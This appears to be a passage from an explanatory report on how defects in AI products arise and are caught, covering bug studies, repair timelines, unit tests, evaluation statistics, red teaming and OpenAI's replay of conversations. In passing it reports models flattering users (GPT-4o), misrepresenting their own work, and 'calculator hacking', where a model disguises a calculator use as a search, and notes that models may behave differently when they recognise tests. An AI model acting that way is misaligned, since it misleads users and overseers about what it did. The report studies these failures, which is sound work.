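Two users with the same underlying problem could therefore file reports that look unrelated. Overall, 37 of the 47 LangChain bugs were crashes, whereas only two of the 82 Codex bugs were crashes and 56 were silent errors. Silent errors give users less warning than crashes, so the low crash count doesn't necessarily mean Codex was more reliable.

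Even published examples of AI defects can be hard to confirm. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) examined 58 faulty deep-learning models and their repaired versions, checking that each matched its original source, that the fault could be reproduced, and that the repair made a statistically significant improvement. Only nine passed all three checks. The other 49 faults weren't necessarily impossible to reproduce, since some may have failed the checks because of poor record-keeping. But the study had access to the models and code, which most users of a commercial chatbot can't provide.

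### Who repairs what

Once developers have confirmed a bug, they still have to decide where to fix it. Of the 255 reports in Chen and colleagues' collection, 62 (24 percent) led to an accepted change in the application code. In 39 (15 percent), developers said the model needed to improve, and in another 38 no developer responded. The rest had no clear outcome. Users had written a proposed repair for 114 of the reports, and developers accepted 43 of these.

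The chance of a repair depended heavily on what the model had done. Developers accepted code changes for 22 of the 62 bugs in which the model gave a tool unexpected values, and these changes often added a check before the tool ran. They accepted changes for only one of the 20 bugs in which the model made a false statement about its work or surroundings. A few lines of code can catch a missing file name but can't easily establish whether an agent really tested a program.

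Many of these repairs work around the model's behaviour without changing it. In LangChain, a model kept putting the label "SQLQuery:" in front of its database queries, so the developers wrote code to remove it. Gemini CLI's model sometimes returned an empty reply, and the program then silently dropped the user's latest message. The repair made the program retry the request and display an error if every attempt failed, so users no longer lost a message without knowing it.

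Developers are also less likely to write tests for such repairs. Zhang, Zhang and Tan found that the part of a framework that communicates with models had the most bugs, but only 47 percent of fixes to it came with a test, compared with 66 percent of fixes to the part that coordinates agents. This is probably because developers find predictable code easier to test. Without a test, a later change can bring the bug back unnoticed.

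Issues in agent software have also been hard to repair automatically. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which three AI coding agents resolved 0.7 to 3.3 percent of the issues in agent software, compared with 18 to 32 percent of those in traditional software. All three agents are early systems, so the absolute figures are out of date. The gap between the two kinds of software is more informative, though it may also have narrowed.

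*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, by Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of bug. The study sampled 386 reports and fixes from 40 open-source systems that used machine learning. Of these, 109 were bugs affecting a machine-learning component, 119 were other bugs, and 158 either were not real bugs or lacked enough information to tell.

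Fixing the machine-learning bugs took more commits (separately saved sets of changes) than fixing the ordinary bugs. The difference was 0.34 on a measure called Cliff's delta, a medium effect. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-learning bug needed more commits than a randomly chosen ordinary bug, minus the chance that it needed fewer. A value of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means that every machine-learning bug needed more. The fixes also involved more people (0.27) and more changed lines (0.16), which are smaller effects.

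Despite this, the time from opening to closing a report did not differ significantly between the two kinds of bug. That time includes days when nobody was working on the bug, so it is a poor measure of effort. The researchers also suggest that developers may have given machine-learning bugs priority. Developers were more careful with machine-learning fixes, accepting 14 percent of them without a review, compared with 38 percent of other fixes. About 5 percent of bugs of both kinds had to be reopened.

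The comparison predates today's language-model products, and it defines a machine-learning bug as anything that affects a machine-learning component, including an incompatible software library. Required software and dependencies were the largest topic among the fixes, at 19 percent. The study therefore shows that bugs in and around machine-learning components took more work to fix, but it can't show how much of that work was due to trained behaviour.

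The table compares an ordinary bug with the four kinds of defect in AI products. It describes typical cases, and individual bugs can differ.

| Kind of defect | Symptom | Reproducibility | Location of the cause | Usual repair | Side effects of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | A crash or a result that is clearly wrong | The same input usually fails again | A few lines of code | Correct the code | Mostly limited to code that depends on the change |
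| Prompt and the code that assembles it | Ignored instructions, lost context or worse answers | Varies between runs, even with the same prompt | The wording, or code that adds or drops text | Edit the wording or correct the code | New wording can alter unrelated replies |
| Output handling | A crash, repeated attempts or a wrong action | Good if somebody saved the reply | A missing or faulty check | Check the reply, then ask again or stop | Strict checks can reject good replies, and new attempts cost time |
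| Serving system | Slightly worse answers, stray characters or a crash | May depend on the chip, the server or other users' requests | Routing, configuration or numerical code | Correct the fault or roll back | The service may become slower or more expensive |
| Trained behaviour | A habit or tendency across many replies | Appears as a rate over many replies | Rewards and examples, with effects throughout the model | Edit the prompt or roll back, then retrain | Retraining can change other behaviour, and a rollback also removes improvements |

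AI products differ most from ordinary software in the last column, because developers have to run the product to find out what else a new prompt or a retrained model has changed.

### From release to repair

The table below gives the time between a defect's release and its repair for seven incidents from earlier sections, using only dates the companies published.

| Defect | Released | Repaired | Time |
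|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | July 7, 2025 | July 8, 2025, when xAI switched the bot off | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | About April 29, 2025, when the rollback finished | About 4 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |
| Claude Code's caching bug | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025, with the first fix | 30 days |
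| Claude Code's lower effort setting | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025 | March 2026, when OpenAI removed the reward | Several months |

"Repaired" means different things in different rows. Switching Grok off stopped the posts but didn't correct the defect, and removing the goblin reward came too late to help GPT-5.5. The effort setting was a deliberate choice that Anthropic later reversed.

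The kind of defect doesn't determine how long a repair takes. The flattery in the GPT-4o update and the goblins both came from training, but the flattery lasted four days and the goblins several months. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the flattery was obvious and potentially harmful, whereas an occasional goblin was easy to ignore. Defects with conventional causes can also take a long time to fix. OpenAI took 100 days to fix the Codex update that slowed down some scientific software, although it needed only one day once a user had reported the cause.

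In several of these cases, finding the problem took much longer than fixing it. Anthropic's engineers spent more than a week tracing the caching bug, whereas OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery on the day it recognised the problem. The time needed to find and fix a defect seems to depend more on how visible it is and whether there is a good version to go back to than on whether its cause is new or old.

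These seven incidents are a selected sample, because companies mostly explain failures in public after customers complain or journalists notice. The table therefore leaves out faults that engineers fixed within minutes and those that nobody has traced. Four of the seven come from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed, dated accounts. Those accounts make its defects easier to count, but the count isn't evidence that Anthropic has more defects than other companies or takes longer to repair them.

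## What is checked before release, and what can each check detect?

In at least five of those seven incidents, the company had tested the change before releasing it. Each kind of check compares part of the product with a particular standard, so it can find some defects but not others. Developers usually begin with tests that run in seconds on a programmer's computer and finish by trying the new version on a few real users.

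| Check | What decides pass or fail | Defects it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | An exact expected result | Faults in the code that builds prompts or handles output |
| Format check | A rule about a reply's form or values | Malformed replies, whatever their cause |
| Offline evaluation | A score, compared with a minimum or with the current version | Faults in prompts and trained behaviour, and some in serving |
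| Grading by people or models | A judgement against written criteria | The same, for replies with no single right answer |
| Expert hands-on testing | The testers' opinion | Frequent, noticeable faults of all four kinds |
| Adversarial testing | Whether an attack achieves its aim | Exploitable trained behaviour and missing limits in the application code |
| A/B test | Users' ratings and habits | Faults of all four kinds, if users dislike the result |
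| Canary release | Errors, delays and complaints, compared with the rest of the service | Crashes and common faults, especially in code and serving |

### Unit tests

A unit test runs a small piece of application code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For the invoice product, a programmer might supply the reply `{"date": "2026-03-31", "amount": 1250.00}` and check that the code schedules a payment of $1,250 for March 31. The test uses this reply instead of running the model, so it is quick and gives the same result every time.

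The stand-in also limits what the test can find. If a new prompt leads the model to write "March 31" instead, the unit test still passes. The test can't reveal a badly worded prompt, a serving fault or unwanted behavior learned in training, and it covers only the replies the programmer thought of.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how well developers test the code that depends on a model's replies. In ten popular open-source agents, this code made up 22 percent of the lines on average, and the projects' own tests ran only 44 percent of those lines. A test can also run a faulty line and still pass, so the researchers planted small faults in the code and counted how many made a test fail. On average, 34 percent did. The share ranged from 4 percent for RD-Agent, a research tool, to 71 percent for the coding agent Kimi Code, so thorough testing of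 this code is possible but uncommon.

Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests specifically for this code. Its tests caught 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, while the best general-purpose test generator caught two. The specialised tests still missed more than four-fifths of these bugs. On the latest versions of the agents, the tool found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

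Developers of AI agents rarely test their prompts. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted 759 test functions from agent frameworks and applications by hand. About 1 percent tested a prompt and 5 percent tested the model, while 39 percent of the tests in applications covered tools, databases and similar components. In earlier machine-learning software, tests of the model accounted for 24 to 30 percent of the testing effort. Some of this shift is sensible, because agent developers use models trained by others. But they write their own prompts, which can stop working when the model changes.

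The study covers unit tests, so it may miss evaluations that developers keep elsewhere. But it also excluded 705 of 1,144 otherwise eligible applications because they had no more than one test file. The typical agent project therefore probably has fewer tests than the sample suggests.

### 1,553 passing tests

In *All Green, Still Broken*, Bilal and Mughal (2026) describe a rental-search assistant they built. One language model screens property listings and another drafts messages to landlords. In six weeks the test suite grew to 1,553 cases, all of which had to pass before each release. In the same period the project recorded 252 bug fixes, and six defects that users could see reached the live product, including a repeat of one the developers had already fixed.

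In one case, the buttons for choosing a budget did nothing. The page and the code behind it were each correct, but no test had pressed a button in a running browser. In another case, people in the product's second country couldn't save a search because a rule still assumed the first country. The rule had a passing unit test, but nobody had tried it as a user there.

Bilal and Mughal sorted the 252 fixes by keywords in the developers' messages and found that 110 of them (44 percent) were at points where a unit test uses a stand-in for something real, such as the browser, the second country's settings or the next step in a user's task. They now run an end-to-end test of each changed feature in the live interface before calling it finished.

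The study covers one product, and sorting by keywords is imprecise. None of the six defects came from a model's reply. An AI product can have all the testing problems of an ordinary website, and its unit tests replace the model, like other components, with a stand-in. End-to-end tests also miss some defects, such as Claude Code's caching bug.

### Format checks

Developers can run a format check on a set of test replies before release and on every reply afterwards. The check compares each reply with a rule, so it doesn't require a known right answer. For example, after the faults of August 2025, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

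Some rules cover content as well as form. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a program that checks a model's written summary of structured data, claim by claim. The program checks that the cited evidence exists, that the summary names only permitted people or things, that every number appears in the data, and that each type of claim cites the right type of evidence. It can send failed claims back to the model for correction and then delete any that still fail. In the worst result across 150 test cases, a model's summaries contained 388 numbers that failed the check. After one round of correction, the worst result was 97 such numbers.

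Filtering out fabricated claims protects the reader, but the model still fabricates as often as before. A team that looks only at the filtered text could miss a decline in the model, prompt or serving system. If the team also records how often the filter removes something, a sudden rise can warn them of such a decline.

### Offline evaluations

OpenAI's offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be. A release might have to reach a minimum score or do at least as well as the current version.

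Evaluations can reveal a bad prompt or unwanted model behavior if the tasks happen to trigger the problem. They can find a serving fault only if the test requests pass through the same servers as customers' requests. Many projects have no evaluations. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 open-source agents and found conventional tests in 137, but evaluations, benchmarks or attack scenarios in only 78. They did not check whether the tests worked.

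Ordinary testing tools are also poorly suited to AI agents, because they check for one definite result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends tools that can evaluate a whole set of runs. A test might then pass if the agent completes a task in at least 95 of 100 attempts.

### Is a three-point drop real?

Suppose the current version of a coding assistant solves 400 of 500 tasks, or 80 percent, and a new version solves 385, or 77 percent. The new version may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance, because the 500 tasks are only a sample of what users might ask and the model's replies vary between runs.

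Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats evaluations as experiments and sets out the statistics for judging such differences. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks that are each right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is 1.79 percentage points for the old version and 1.88 for the new one. If the team treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(1.79² + 1.88²), or 2.60 points. The 3-point drop is then about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so most analysts would not call the drop evidence of a decline.

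But both versions attempted the same 500 tasks, and a hard task tends to be hard for both. Comparing the results task by task removes much of that shared variation. Suppose the results were:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 375 | 25 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 90 |

The team scores each task as −1 if it became wrong, +1 if it became right and 0 if nothing changed. The average is −15/500, the same drop of 3 points. The standard error now comes from the spread of these differences:

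paired standard error = √(variance of the differences / *n*) = √(0.0692 / 500) = 1.18 points

The drop is now about 2.5 standard errors, and one this large would occur by chance only about one time in 90. The scores haven't changed, but the paired comparison gives good evidence that the new version is worse. It requires no extra testing if the team has kept the result for each task.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks an evaluation needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, it comes to:

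*n* ≈ 7.85 × variance of the differences / δ²

If results change as often as in this example, detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 600 tasks, and a drop of 1 point takes about 5,500. Small evaluations can therefore miss declines that matter to a product with millions of users.

The simple formulas assume the tasks are independent. Some evaluations ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Running each task several times reduces the noise from sampling. In one of his worked examples, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour the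 team wants to measure and can make the scores noisier.

A team that runs many evaluations can also expect false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or a standard error for the 3 percent drop it traced to Claude Code's length limit, but the drop appeared with two models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

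### Regressions hidden by an average

The 25 newly wrong tasks deserve attention whatever happens to the score, because gains on other tasks can hide such regressions in the average. If the new version had also got right 25 tasks that the old version got wrong, both would score 80 percent, and no test of the average would show a problem, however many tasks it used. Yet people who relied on the product for the 25 lost tasks would find it worse.

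A newly wrong task may be a chance failure rather than a regression. If a model solves a task on 90 percent of runs, then in 9 percent of pairs of runs on the same version, the first will be right and the second wrong. A team can run each of the 25 tasks ten more times on both versions, then discard those with similar success rates. If most of the remaining tasks involve dates, for example, the team has a specific fault to investigate.

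In ordinary software, one failed regression test usually stops a release. Applying that rule to every task in a large evaluation would stop nearly every model update, because some tasks almost always get worse. A more practical rule is to choose a few tasks that the product must always handle, test those repeatedly, and let people decide whether gains on the other tasks justify the losses.

### Grading by people and models

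A program can score a coding task by running the code, but a person or a second language model has to grade a summary or a piece of advice.

Hasan and colleagues reproduce a test of this kind from an application that retrieves parts of a CV to suit a job advert. The grader checks whether the output names the right company and no other, and the test passes if the grader's score is 0.7 or above. A simple text search could check for the right name, but it couldn't easily recognise every other company name, so the grader is useful for the second condition. Only about 1 percent of the application tests in the study used DeepEval, the framework behind this test.

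A grader's mistakes can hide a decline. Suppose it marks 10 percent of good replies as bad and 10 percent of bad replies as good. A true fall in good replies from 80 to 77 percent then appears as a fall from 74 to 71.6 percent, which is 2.4 points instead of 3. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a grader that overrates flattering replies will give a more flattering model a higher score. Teams can estimate both problems by having people grade a sample of the same replies. They also need to use the same grader when comparing two versions, because changing the grader can change the score even if the product is the same.

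### Experts and attackers

OpenAI informally calls its experts' sessions with a new model "vibe checks". The testers know the company's Model Spec well, but they also rely on taste. They can notice faults that a fixed evaluation would miss because nobody had thought to measure them, as some testers did with GPT-4o.

Hands-on testing is much weaker against rare faults. Suppose a serving fault spoils 0.8 percent of requests, the share that Anthropic's misrouting bug affected at first. A tester who tries 100 random requests will miss it completely with probability:

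0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.45

So the fault goes undetected 45 percent of the time even if every spoiled reply is obviously bad, and 67 percent of the time if only half of them look bad. A tester needs about 373 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one spoiled reply, and must then recognise that one odd reply in several hundred is a symptom rather than bad luck.

Adversarial testers, often called red teams, try to make the product misbehave. An attack succeeds if it achieves a stated aim, such as extracting a private file, and the company decides how much success it will tolerate. These tests can reveal trained behaviour that an attacker could exploit and application code that gives the model too much power. They may miss faults that annoy ordinary users, because attackers use the product differently.

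Developers can turn part of this work into ordinary tests. For instance, the agent Browser Use has tests confirming that it blocks forbidden websites and removes password fields before the model reads a page. Application code enforces these limits, so a test can have a definite result however the model behaves. Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 95 of the 157 projects, but tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only eight.

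Companies don't treat every bad result as a reason to stop a release. In early 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its evaluations of fabrication and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch a model.

### Trying the product on real users

In an A/B test, some users are randomly assigned the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a consistent difference probably comes from the new version. The test needs no written specification because users judge the replies themselves, and it runs on real conversations, using the product's own prompts and servers.

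This also means it misses harm that users like or don't notice. A user may well give a thumbs-up to a confident, tidy answer that contains a fabricated court case. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its A/B test for a similar reason.

A canary release also gives the new version to a small share of users, but its main purpose is to limit the damage if something breaks. Engineers compare the new version's errors, delays and complaints with those in the rest of the service, and stop the release if it does worse. Suppose one request in 10,000 normally fails. If a new version crashes on an additional 0.8 percent of requests, its error rate is about eighty times the normal rate, and monitoring software can raise an alarm almost immediately.

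A fault that only lowers quality is much harder to detect. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 1 percent of replies, and to 10 percent of the replies that the fault affects. If the fault affects 0.8 percent of replies, the overall rate rises to about 1.07 percent. By Miller's method, a team would need about 310,000 replies from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A service as large as ChatGPT could collect that many quickly, but a small company might never do so.

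How long a canary release lasts also affects which defects it can detect. A 30-minute canary release could not have revealed Claude Code's caching bug, because no session would have been idle for an hour. Some companies therefore add a soak period, a minimum time that a change must spend in limited use before everyone receives it.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a check that falls between an offline evaluation and a test on real users. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes information that could identify them. It then deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count each kind of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use. OpenAI uses the rate in the replayed conversations to forecast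 the rate after release, and can later compare the two.

Models may recognise hand-written tests and behave differently in them, but replayed conversations are harder to distinguish from real ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100 percent of items in traditional evaluations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results from about 1.3 million conversations. It concentrates on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In 13 cases, replay could be compared with OpenAI's usual evaluation, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Replay correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of those cases, and the usual evaluation did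 so in seven.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with the simple assumption that each of 20 behaviours would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 and showed no overall advantage. The simple assumption did well because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which matter most to a release decision, replay was closer for eight. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they used a method that OpenAI had improved after releasing GPT-5.4, so the forecasts are slightly weaker evidence than ones made entirely before the launch.

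The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the replay software and the live service, so a check of trained behaviour can be badly wrong because of the software around the model. They estimate that if the replay environment had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

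Calculator hacking is also the best example of what replay could catch. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. That result is retrospective, but the search looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and didn't need an existing test for this one.

Replay can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still needs adversarial testing for rare but serious failures. It also shows only how the new model continues conversations users had with an older one, and users may ask a more capable model for different things. The main study excluded business customers, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

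Agents are harder to replay because their commands can change files or contact other systems. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second language model imitated the tools' responses. At first, the imitation sessions were mistaken for real ones in 11.6 percent of comparisons. When the second model could consult the project's files and records of earlier tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

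Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Despite the larger error, the public data is still useful for an independent check.

### Controls that companies added after incidents

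OpenAI and Anthropic both announced new controls when they explained their failures.

| Announcement | New control | Incident behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Bad behaviour can block a launch, even if the measurements look good | GPT-4o's flattery |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Volunteers sometimes try a model before its launch | GPT-4o's flattery |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Quality evaluations run continuously on the live service | Claude's misrouted requests |
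| Anthropic, April 2026 | Every change to Claude Code's system prompt goes through broad evaluations on each model, with line-by-line ablation | Claude Code's length limit |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes that might make the product less intelligent get a soak period and a gradual rollout | Claude Code's three faults |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | More staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public | Claude Code's three faults |

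Each control addresses a gap that an incident had exposed. OpenAI's first change is the most important for trained behaviour, because it lets testers' doubts count against a launch even when scores are good. It is also the hardest to apply consistently, because someone still has to decide how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to set that threshold high.

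Line-by-line ablation can identify a harmful instruction that looks harmless. But if two lines each cause the same harm, removing either one changes nothing, so the test misses both. Testing every pair would solve this but would take 4,950 runs for a prompt of 100 lines. Even the 100 single-line runs would produce about five false alarms at the usual 5% significance threshold if none of the lines had any effect.

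Evaluations on the live service would probably have detected the misrouting of Claude requests at its peak, but probably not in the first weeks, when it affected few requests, unless they also recorded which kind of server handled each request.

There is little public evidence that the controls have worked. Six months after Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, its evaluations failed to reproduce the early complaints about Claude Code. But these faults were in the product's settings, application code and prompt, while the 2025 controls concerned the serving system, so this isn't a fair test of them. One small sign of progress is that Anthropic could immediately confirm in 2026 that the serving system was healthy, while in 2025 it had needed weeks to find the faults there. The company doesn't say whether the new evaluations were the reason.

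OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. After promising in May 2025 to treat behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, it released GPT-5.1 that November with both calculator hacking and a growing tendency to mention goblins. The company had added evaluations for flattery, so the new control may have worked on that problem and missed these two. Readers can't tell from the companies' announcements, which were published before the controls had produced results. Replay is easier to judge from outside because OpenAI has published its forecasts alongside the rates it later measured, including the forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21.
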